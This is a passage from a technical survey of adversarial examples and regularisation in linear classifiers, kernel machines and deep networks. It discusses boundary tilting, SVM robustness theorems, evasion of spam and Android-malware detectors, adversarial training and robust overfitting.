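### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin used the deviation angle to sort adversarial examples into three types, by comparing each classifier with the most accurate linear classifier for the task.

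| Type | Deviation angle of the classifier | Relation to accuracy | Values of C in the 3-versus-7 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | Present even in the nearest-centroid classifier | 10⁻⁵ (angle almost zero) |
| 1 | Up to that of the most accurate linear classifier | Tilting improves accuracy | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |
| 2 | Larger than that | Tilting brings no gain in accuracy | 10⁻¹ to 10 |

If a classifier has type 2 examples, better training could make it harder to fool without making it less accurate, since another linear classifier is at least as accurate and harder to fool. Tanay and Griffin attribute only type 2 to overfitting. They attribute types 0 and 1 to the limits of linear models, which can't represent the features that really distinguish the classes.

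### Vulnerability without overfitting

Good regularisation doesn't remove adversarial examples of types 0 and 1. If the deviation angle in the 3-versus-7 test rose linearly, it was about 44° at the most accurate setting, which would put the average distance to the boundary 28% below its maximum. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that type 1 examples could be very strong on some problems.

Type 0 examples can also be strong. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, a tiny change to each one was enough to defeat an accurate classifier with equal weights. The nearest-centroid classifier for that problem also has equal weights, so θ is zero and there is no overfitting. However, the centroids are only 4 apart, so the average distance to the boundary is 2, which is 2% of the L2 length of a typical input (about 100). Overfitting reduces cos θ in the formula ½‖j − i‖ cos θ, but weak features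 make ‖j − i‖ small compared with the inputs, and regularisation cannot change that.

Regularisation can also fail to prevent tilting. Tanay and Griffin trained soft-margin SVMs on the 3s and 7s after each of two standard kinds of preprocessing, choosing C for the best performance. Pixelwise normalisation rescales every pixel to the same variance. PCA whitening does the same for the principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation in the images. The test errors were 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly better than without preprocessing. But when they converted the weights back to ordinary pixels, the deviation angles were 0.95 and 1.00 times a right angle.

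The rescaling explains this, because a weight u on a pixel rescaled by its standard deviation σ is equivalent to a weight u/σ on the original pixel. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.2 for a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 100 for one with a standard deviation of 0.001. The L2 penalty applies to u, so it is the same in both cases. After pixelwise normalisation, a few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weights, and an attacker could change the classifier's answer without altering the digit. After whitening, a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the answer, because rounding errors had left a tiny variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. Even random noise could fool that classifier. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid the problem.

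These classifiers were severely tilted but did very well on new images, so test accuracy does not reveal this kind of tilt. The result also means that an L2 penalty protects against an L2 attack on the pixels only if the penalized weights are on the same scale as those pixels.

Many neural networks use batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's weighted sum across a small batch of training examples. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva, Tanay and colleagues compared networks with and without it. On SVHN, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under a max-norm PGD attack from 27.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, one network's clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.7%, while its accuracy under attack fell from 52.9% to 35.7%.

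The pattern resembles the preprocessing failure, but Galloway and colleagues explain it differently. They argue that batch normalisation discards information about the distances between inputs, and they didn't measure tilting. When they replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, vulnerability no longer depended on the input dimension. This suggests that batch normalisation contributed to the trend that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had measured.

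### Do deep networks have tilted boundaries?

Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, caused by a non-linear form of tilting. Their evidence was that the perturbations are similarly faint, high-frequency and meaningless to people. This is weak evidence, because a fully connected network with random weights also has a gradient that looks like noise, without any overfitting. By 2018 they were more cautious, noting that weight decay had helped a small network on MNIST but, in their experience, helped less as models became more non-linear.

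Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that tilting is at least possible in a network. They altered the linear layers of trained networks to make them more sensitive to components of low variance. This made the networks vulnerable without hurting their test performance. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which was enough to make a network respond to an imperceptible signal chosen by the attacker. They created the sensitivity deliberately in both cases.

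If ordinary training tilts boundaries in the same way, adversarial perturbations should push images out of the region that real images occupy. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) tested this in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* with a generative model that compresses an image and rebuilds it as something typical of the training data. They measured an image's distance from the region of real images by how much it differed from its rebuilt version. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples of normally trained networks were further from that region than those of adversarially trained networks. In a two-dimensional problem, where they could plot the boundary, normal training tilted it along the direction of low variance and adversarial training removed the tilt.

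Kim and colleagues offered tilting only as a conjecture to explain the image results, and other explanations predict the same observation. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) sets out a different geometric theory that also implies adversarial examples outside the data region.

Measurements of the boundary's position support the tilting explanation less well. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) split images into groups of patterns, from coarse (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency), and measured how large a change within each group had to be to fool a network. Fine patterns usually vary least in photographs, so simple tilting would bring the boundary closest in those directions. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary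 was instead close along coarse patterns and far along fine ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were fairly uniform.

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the coarse and fine patterns in the training images, the short distances to the boundary on MNIST and ImageNet largely moved with them. They concluded that networks place boundaries along directions that help to tell the classes apart and are mostly insensitive to the rest. In support of this, removing the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images made the network much less sensitive to them. These results are strong evidence against a general tilt towards fine patterns, but they don't exclude tilting along other directions of low variance, since a group of frequencies can mix useful directions with useless ones.

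In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary point nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In a normally trained network, the perturbations were still hard to see in the fiftieth direction.

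A boundary that runs alongside the data should be close to it. But with flat boundaries like those in Tanay and Griffin's analysis, a linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine locally shortest paths from each image to a boundary, one for each competing class, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The network has more, so its boundary must bend, and Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at every boundary point they examined. They leave the connection between this geometry and overfitting to future work.

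### Untrained and undertrained directions

According to two theoretical studies, directions of low variance matter, but not because of overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) deals with data that has no variance in some directions. Each training step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. If no input extends in a certain direction, training never changes the weights in that direction, and they keep their random starting values.

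Those leftover weights have no effect on clean inputs, but an attacker can use them. Suppose k of a network's m hidden neurons are on, and the data are flat in ℓ of the d input dimensions. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gradient in the flat directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

If half the neurons are on and 80% of the dimensions are flat, the gradient has a length of 0.45. For an input with 150,528 features and an L2 length of 388, a score of 3 would reach zero after a step of about 7 if the gradient stayed the same. Under further conditions, a single direction provably works for every input, although the size of the step needed varies.

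L2 regularisation helps here too, even though there is no overfitting to prevent. It multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.001, they shrink to 5% of their original size after 3,000 steps. So if regularisation makes a model more robust, that does not prove that overfitting had made it vulnerable.

Melamed and colleagues tested another remedy, smaller starting weights, on MNIST images that they had reduced to 32 dimensions. The smaller weights made a three-layer network more robust to attacks in the flat directions and to unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed its robustness to attacks within the 32 dimensions. Ordinary images are only approximately flat. In CIFAR-10, for example, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance. The filtered CIFAR-10 experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues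 seems to conflict with these findings, since that network became less sensitive in the directions they had emptied. Weight decay, which is common in such training, could explain the difference.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, argue that some low-variance directions help separate the classes, but that training stops before the model has learned to use them. In their example, a classifier separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak distinguishes the two in those cases, but it varies much less. For simple linear models, they prove that the time needed to learn a low-variance feature grows with the square of the ratio of the larger standard deviation to the smaller. If wing length has 100 times the standard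 deviation of the beak feature, learning to use the beak properly can take about 10,000 times as long. Until then, the boundary classifies nearly everything correctly but lies too close to the data.

Longer training should make the model easier to fool if the boundary tilts to fit noise, as in the overfitting account, but harder to fool if the boundary is still moving towards its best position, as in this explanation. Haldar and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs and on CIFAR-10 for 4,000. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs and clean accuracy soon levelled off, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 60% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. Networks with batch normalisation showed no such gain.

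That 60% is higher than the 52.84% that the locally linear network LLR kept under AutoAttack, but Haldar and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD. After thousands of epochs, a network can become so confident that its loss gradient is almost zero, which would stall PGD as flat scores stalled the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore be a failure of the attack. Testing with AutoAttack would help to settle whether long training moves the boundary away from the data.

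## Regularisation as protection in linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin cited a theorem to support their view that regularisation makes classifiers harder to fool. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) that, under certain conditions, training an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it without the penalty while an attacker perturbs the training examples.

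### A penalty equal to the worst attack

The attacker in the theorem may move any of the training examples, provided that the sizes of all the moves add up to no more than c. The SVM minimises the total hinge loss, the sum of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), that results from the most damaging moves. For any w and b, this worst-case loss equals

c × (dual norm of w) + Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The first term is a penalty on the weights, and the second is the ordinary loss on clean data. If the attacker's changes are limited in L2 norm, the penalty is the L2 norm of the weights. The standard SVM penalises the square of that norm, but this only changes which penalty strength produces each classifier.

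The proof relies on the fact that the hinge loss rises by no more than y(w·x + b) falls. Moving an example by a distance r lowers y(w·x + b) by at most r times the dual norm of w, so an attacker with a total budget c can raise the total loss by at most c times the dual norm. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, because its loss rises by exactly as much as y(w·x + b) falls. For example, if c is 0.2, the dual norm is 3, and a misclassified example has a y(w·x + b) of −0.5, the attack lowers this value by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to −1.1. The loss rises from 1.5 to 2.1, an increase equal to the regularisation penalty.

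One condition for the equivalence is that no linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, which guarantees that the attacker always has a misclassified example to move. If y(w·x + b) were at least 3 for every example, the same attack would leave every loss at zero, but the penalty would still add 0.6, so it would only be an upper limit on the damage. The hard-margin SVM fitted all the images in Tanay and Griffin's noise test, so they were separable and the equivalence isn't exact there.

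The other condition, that the examples share the budget c, matters more for evasion. With 1,000 examples and a c of 1, the attacker can move one example by 1 or all of them by 0.001 each. But at test time each input has its own budget, so an evasion attacker disturbs every input in the worst way at once. Xu and colleagues considered this too pessimistic an assumption about noise. If each of m training examples could move by c, the moves could add up to mc, and the penalty might have to be m times as large to cover them.

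The theorem also helps explain the preprocessing failure in which regularised SVMs still had badly tilted boundaries. According to Xu and colleagues, rescaling all features to the same variance amounts to assuming that disturbances are larger in features that vary more. An attacker who can change every pixel by the same amount violates that assumption at pixels that hardly vary.

### Adversarial logistic regression

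Goodfellow and colleagues gave each training example its own budget. In logistic regression, the strongest max-norm attack lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. Substituting this into the loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), gives

log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁]))

Minimising this expression trains the classifier against the strongest possible attack without having to search for one. It resembles logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which minimises

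log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁

Both versions discourage a large ‖w‖₁, but the L1 penalty does so with a constant strength λ. In adversarial training, the strength for each example is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the attack:

| y(w·x + b) after the attack | Probability of the wrong class | Pressure to reduce ‖w‖₁, adversarial training | Pressure to reduce ‖w‖₁, L1 penalty |
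|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.88ε | λ |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50ε | λ |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12ε | λ |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007ε | λ |

The pressure on the weights fades once the model classifies an example confidently even under attack. A model can't remove this pressure simply by increasing its weights. Doubling w and b doubles both y(w·x + b) and ε‖w‖₁, so the model becomes more confident about examples that already withstand the attack, but its loss increases on those that don't.

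Goodfellow and colleagues therefore described the L1 penalty as more "worst case" than adversarial training. The penalty overestimates the attacker even more when there are several classes, because it assumes the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each class's score. A single perturbation affects all the scores and can rarely line up with every class's weights.

Adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that is already too simple for the data. Many examples are still misclassified after the attack, so the penalty on the weights stays high.

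### Choosing the penalty to match the attack

An attacker with budget ε can shift the score by up to ε times the dual norm of the weights, so the regulariser should penalise that norm. The penalty should be L1 against max-norm attacks, L2 against L2 attacks, and max-norm against L1 attacks. An L1 budget models an attacker who makes large changes to a few features, such as a spammer who replaces several words.

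An invented example with 100 features shows why the choice matters. One classifier gives four features a weight of 0.5 and the rest zero, while the other gives every feature a weight of 0.1. Both have an L2 norm of 1 and give the original input a score of 0.95.

| | Concentrated weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 2 | 10 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 1 |
| Max norm | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Features the attacker must change by 1 to cross the boundary | 2 | 10 |
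| Change that reaches the boundary if applied to every feature | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The classifier with evenly spread weights is five times better than the other against an attacker who can change a few features freely, but five times worse against one who can change all the features slightly. An L2 penalty is the same for both classifiers.

Spreading weight evenly across features therefore protects a linear classifier against some attackers but makes it more vulnerable to others, such as the max-norm attacker in the earlier example with 10,000 weak features.

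### Spam and PDF malware

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compared SVMs with different penalties on two datasets. One contained about 75,000 emails, each represented by the presence or absence of 200 words, and the other contained about 11,500 PDF files, each represented by counts of 114 keywords. For each of five runs, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples and trained on half. The simulated attacker knew the classifier and could change a limited number of words in an email or add a limited number of keywords to a PDF.

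As the number of changes rose, the SVM with the max-norm penalty lost accuracy most slowly on both datasets, as the theory predicts. In a related experiment on handwritten digits, Russu (2017) found in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* that attacks on a few pixels were less effective against the max-norm SVM, while attacks spread over many pixels were less effective against the standard L2 SVM.

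A classifier with evenly spread weights has to store and compute every feature, which is demanding on a small device. The first of these studies therefore proposed a penalty combining the two norms, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, where ‖w‖∞ is the max norm. A smaller ρ sets more weights to zero but makes the classifier easier to evade. On the PDF files, this classifier was harder to evade than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that their measure of evenness assumes the attacker can change features in either direction, whereas the PDF attacker could only add keywords.

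### Android malware

The clearest figures come from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017). They studied Drebin, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, system calls, network addresses and similar features an app contains, and scores them with a linear SVM. Their dataset had 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features.

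Their defence, Sec-SVM, kept Drebin's L2 penalty at the same strength but also capped the size of every weight, which has much the same effect as adding a max-norm penalty. The simulated attacker knew all the weights and worked through the features from the largest weight down, adding those that made an app look harmless and removing suspicious ones. The attacker didn't remove features in the app's manifest, because that would break the app.

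When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps, changing two features was enough to cut the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM's rate fell that far only after fifteen changes. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so the most that a single change could lower the score was about a fifth as large in Sec-SVM. A third detector, which averaged 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the apps and features, had a largest weight of about 1 and fell between the two.

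The changes also became harder to make, because attacks on Sec-SVM mostly had to remove features, and a mistake in removing a system call can stop an app from working. Attacks on the standard SVM mostly added features, such as a permission that only 0.05% of malicious apps request.

These results fit the overfitting account only loosely. The strength of the L2 penalty had little effect on accuracy unless it was weak enough to cause overfitting, and the researchers chose a stronger one. The standard SVM was therefore easy to evade without obvious overfitting, and its L2 regulariser was suited to a different attacker.

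The defence reduced accuracy only slightly. Without an attack, the averaged detector found more than 96% of malicious apps at the same false alarm rate, and Sec-SVM found slightly fewer. But capping the weights only delays evasion. After enough changes, the malicious apps had almost the same features as harmless ones, and no classifier using those features could have separated them well.

### Kernel machines

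The rule for choosing a penalty doesn't carry over directly to SVMs with curved boundaries. Their score is Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where the kernel k measures how similar the input x is to a training example xᵢ. Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to these classifiers, but it covers perturbations in the space that the kernel creates. An attack that changes even one feature of the input can slightly alter its similarity to nearly every training example.

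Russu, Demontis and colleagues argued in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016) that security against evasion depends on the choice of kernel. The RBF kernel is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²), and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁). With γ = 0.1, changing one feature of a malicious file by 4 reduces its similarity to the original to 0.67 under the Laplacian kernel but to 0.20 under the RBF kernel. Changing 16 features by 1 each gives 0.20 under both. The Laplacian kernel therefore keeps a file with a few large changes closer to known malicious files, which makes it the better choice against an attacker who makes such changes.

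In his thesis, Russu derives this advice from a limit on how far an attack can lower the score. He derives the matching advice, to use an RBF kernel against attacks on many features, in the same way. The derivation for the RBF kernel has a gap, because it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances. Two moves of 1 in the same direction give a squared distance of 4, but the inequality would allow at most 2. The advice about that kernel is therefore better treated as a rule of thumb.

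Both kernels also affect how the classifier treats unfamiliar inputs. Far from all the training data, every similarity approaches zero and the score approaches b. If b is on the malicious side, an attacker can't evade detection just by making a file unusual, and has to imitate legitimate files. The boundary then encloses the legitimate data, which Russu and colleagues encouraged by weighting errors on the two classes differently and adjusting the kernel. Their tests on spam and PDF malware supported the approach, but a tighter boundary around the legitimate data can cause more false alarms.

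### Why the size of the weights matters

Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that an L2 penalty is equivalent to a kind of attack, but not how it changes the boundary during training. Tanay and Griffin explained this in 2018 by separating the length of the weight vector from its direction. If d(x) is the signed distance from an image to the boundary, the score is ‖w‖ × d(x), where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm. The hinge loss is then max(0, 1 − ‖w‖ × y d(x)). The norm therefore determines which images affect training, as three images at different distances illustrate:

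| Distance from the boundary, y d(x) | Loss if ‖w‖ = 0.1 | Loss if ‖w‖ = 1 | Loss if ‖w‖ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −0.5 (wrong) | 1.05 | 1.5 | 51 |

When the norm is 0.1, all three images contribute to the loss. Moving the boundary 0.1 further from a correctly classified image lowers the loss by 0.01, and so does moving it 0.1 in the right direction for the misclassified one. Minimising the loss is then the same as maximising the average distance to the boundary, which favours a deviation angle of zero. When the norm is 100, only the misclassified image contributes. The boundary can tilt to correct it, and moving closer to the other two images does not raise the loss until the boundary is within 0.01 of them.

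A strong L2 penalty keeps the norm of the weight vector small, so the correctly classified images continue to push the boundary away. Without the penalty, the norm can grow until the misclassified images have the most influence on the boundary. The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, whose loss is close to a straight line when the scores are small.

With an ordinary hinge loss, a correctly classified image affects training only if it is within 1/‖w‖ of the boundary, a zone that shrinks as the weights grow. Adversarial training against an L2 attack with budget ε widens this zone to ε + 1/‖w‖. If ε is 0.3 and ‖w‖ is 100, a correctly classified image at a distance of 0.2 has a loss of 11 instead of zero, so training penalises a boundary that close to the image.

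### The price in clean accuracy

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments on pairs of digits, test error was lowest at an intermediate strength of regularisation. Strengthening regularisation up to that level improved both clean accuracy and robustness, but any further gain in robustness came with lower accuracy.

Strong regularisation can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained with increasing weight decay. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the strongest penalty caused very high errors on some pairs, such as 1s and 8s. The boundary was at almost the same angle as the nearest-centroid classifier's but in the wrong place. The average distance doesn't reflect such a shift because it doesn't depend on the constant b, so a large average distance doesn't guarantee robustness or even accuracy.

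### The limits of regularisation

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) show how much vulnerability can remain in a well-regularised linear classifier when the true classes follow a linear rule. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true rule's score unchanged. Such an attack can use only the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the true weights, so no consistent attack exists if the two sets of weights point in the same direction.

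In the simplest case, the d input features are independent and normally distributed, and a typical input has an L2 length of about 1. If θ is the angle between the learned and true weights, the share of inputs for which a consistent L2 attack can change the classifier's answer is

2Φ(ε√d × sin θ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a budget of 1/√d, this gives 61% at an angle of 60°, 34% at 26° and 11% at 8°. With a fixed budget of 0.1, even an angle of 8° leaves 30% of inputs open to attack when d is 784, and practically all of them when d is 150,528. This supports the linear account for data in which every direction varies equally.

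Vilucchio and colleagues also considered data that vary much more in some directions than in others. For the same angle between the learned and true weights, a classifier was easier to attack if its misplaced weight lay in directions of low variance, which is the same effect as boundary tilting.

They recommend a penalty on the norm dual to the attack, because that norm sets an upper limit on what a consistent attack can achieve. They also analyse training that combines the two approaches by putting the attack inside the loss and an L2 penalty outside it. Both the ordinary robust error and the error under consistent attacks fall as the number of training examples per feature increases, but the error under consistent attacks falls faster.

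Neither error reaches zero with finite data. When the true weights can take any value, even the statistically best estimate remains at some angle to them, so some consistent attacks always remain. Insufficient regularisation, the cause given in the overfitting account, therefore cannot fully explain this vulnerability. The exception is when the true weights are known to be sparse or to take only certain values, because enough examples can then determine them exactly.

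## Regularisation and overfitting in deep networks

In a linear classifier, a penalty on the right norm of the weights directly limits how far an attacker can shift the score. In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weight vector. It combines the weights of all the layers and differs from image to image, so a penalty on the weights controls it only indirectly.

Accurate networks also have little ordinary overfitting left to remove. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes a normally trained network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under a max-norm attack with a budget of 8/255. Perfect generalisation would raise its clean accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Overfitting could still cause this vulnerability, because a boundary can tilt towards the data with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy therefore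 can't show whether a regulariser helps against evasion, so researchers have to attack the regularised network.

### Penalties, noise and ensembles

Goodfellow and colleagues tried several standard regularisers on maxout networks for MNIST, including an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights. Adversarial training had worked well with an ε of 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was too large, and the network got stuck with an error of more than 5% on the training data. With smaller coefficients the network trained normally, but the penalty had no regularising benefit.

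Their explanation was that the penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and does so even more in a deep network than in a linear classifier with several classes. The penalty can also be too small. In a ReLU or maxout network, halving the first layer's weights and constants and doubling the next layer's weights leaves every score unchanged. The L1 penalty falls by half, but the network is just as easy to fool.

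The L1 experiment is weak evidence about evasion, because Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate under attack for the penalised networks. They did give one for networks trained on noisy images and for the ensemble of twelve:

| Maxout networks on MNIST | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4% |
| Training with each pixel raised or lowered by ε at random | 86.2% |
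| Training with random changes of up to ε per pixel | 90.4% |
| Twelve networks averaged, attack aimed at all of them | 91.1% |
| Twelve networks averaged, attack aimed at one of them | 87.9% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Training with random noise fails as a defence because the noise rarely changes the network's classification, which is also why it fails as an attack. In the earlier linear example, with 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05, random changes of 0.25 per pixel typically shift the score by about 0.35, while the sign attack shifts it by 9.8. The chance that such noise pushes an image with a score of 2 across the boundary is less than one in a hundred million. Training with noise therefore almost never gives the network an altered image that it gets wrong, and the noise sometimes even lowers the loss.

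The ensemble result is more surprising, because an attack designed against only one of the twelve networks still made their averaged prediction wrong on 87.9% of the images.

Later attempts to gain robustness from regularisation alone have had mixed results. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 0.26% for Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks and 1.35% for Manifold Regularization. CURE and LLR, which penalise non-linearity in the loss, did far better, and both target the perturbations an attacker would use with their penalties.

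### Weight decay in a small network

Tanay and Griffin returned to weight decay in 2018, using an L2 penalty instead of L1. Because a ReLU network is linear near any image, their argument about the size of the weights also applies to these networks, with the length of the input gradient replacing the norm of the weights. Weight decay tends to shorten the gradient at every image at once, so they described strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training.

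To test this, they trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the ten MNIST digits for 50 epochs, differing only in weight decay, which was 0.0001 for one and 0.1 for the other. Stronger decay cut the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. The network with stronger decay finished with about equal training and test errors, so it had hardly overfitted, and its filters were smoother.

Tanay and Griffin then took one image of each digit and altered it by following the gradient until the network classified it as the next digit up (with 9 becoming 0) with a probability of about 0.95. Before the attacks, they rescaled each network's outputs so that its median confidence on clean test images was 0.95. Without this step, a network with small weights could seem robust only because it is less confident and so needs a bigger change to reach 0.95. After rescaling, the network with strong weight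 decay still needed larger perturbations, and they looked more like meaningful changes to the digit.

Ten images are a small sample, and Tanay and Griffin reported no robust error rate. The experiment also doesn't show why the penalty helped. With their settings and the full MNIST training set, a weight that had no effect on the loss would have shrunk by about 0.5% over the whole run under the weaker penalty, but by more than 99% under the stronger one. The stronger penalty would therefore also have removed the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues blamed for vulnerability in directions in which the data don't vary. Either the removal of those weights or reduced overfitting could explain the result.

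The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different penalties, networks and measures of success. Tanay and Griffin gave no figures for their impression that weight decay helps less in more non-linear networks. They thought the limitation might be superficial, and that paying more attention to the scale of the scores might overcome it. But they also considered a deeper obstacle, which is that weight decay protects a network only against the attack that a linear approximation predicts, and that approximation may be poor in a very non-linear network.

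*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) was more optimistic. It describes a CIFAR-10 model that had about a hundredth of the parameters of the usual baseline and was competitive under max-norm attacks. The model doesn't appear in RobustBench's ranking for such attacks.

### Adversarial training as regularisation

Adversarial training is a regulariser aimed directly at the attack. The version that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014 gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

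½J(θ, x, y) + ½J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to searching through noisy copies of an image for the ones that are hardest to classify.

Adversarial training also reduced overfitting in the ordinary sense. It lowered the test error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84% in a maxout network that already used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. A larger version of the network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its test error averaged 0.78% over five runs.

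Adversarial training reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence when fooled was still 81.4%. The 17.9% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used to train it. The attack also seems to have become less effective at finding errors, since FGSM examples made for the original network caused 19.6% errors in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples made from its own gradient. An attacker who can see a network's gradient should do better than one who can't, so the gradient was probably no longer a good guide to the network's errors.

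The extreme case of overfitting is catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness suddenly collapses during single-step training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that an L2 penalty did not prevent it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the unprotected method collapsed in half its runs.

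Training against many-step PGD attacks is slower but more reliable. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 for the 2018 network that established this approach. Its clean accuracy is 87.14%, well below the normally trained network's 94.78%. Unlike on MNIST, adversarial training did not improve clean accuracy on these photographs.

Adversarial training can reduce robustness when data are very scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) compared adversarial and ordinary training on 20 images from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, using an attack that changes the lighting. With early stopping in both cases, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. With many more images, adversarial training worked better.

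### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, when training continues long after they fit the training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continued adversarial training can instead increase a network's error on attacked test images. They trained a WideResNet, a wide version of the standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. After 100 epochs they cut the learning rate to a tenth, as is common. Robust test error soon dropped to 43.2%, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

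Clean test error gave no warning, since it improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The pattern recurred on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Max norm, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Max norm, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
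| ImageNet | Max norm, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least clear. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, and its error fluctuated widely. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%. Something besides robust overfitting may have contributed to the decline in performance.

The rise in robust error doesn't seem to depend on the particular training method. Robust error also rose from 53.7% to 59.8% with FGSM training that had not collapsed, and from 45.0% to 50.6% with TRADES, which balances the loss on clean and perturbed images. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves, but the error still rose and its lowest point was higher.

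The two CIFAR-10 measurements are the most direct evidence that overfitting makes deep networks easier to evade. They come from the same network at different points in training, and the network became more vulnerable as it fitted its training data more closely. But overfitting accounts for only 8.2 percentage points of the 51.4% error rate under attack. At its best, the network still misclassified 43.2% of images under attack, compared with 13.9% without an attack.

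Excess parameters can't fully explain robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of the network, it still overfitted, but the lowest robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

### Early stopping and other regularisers

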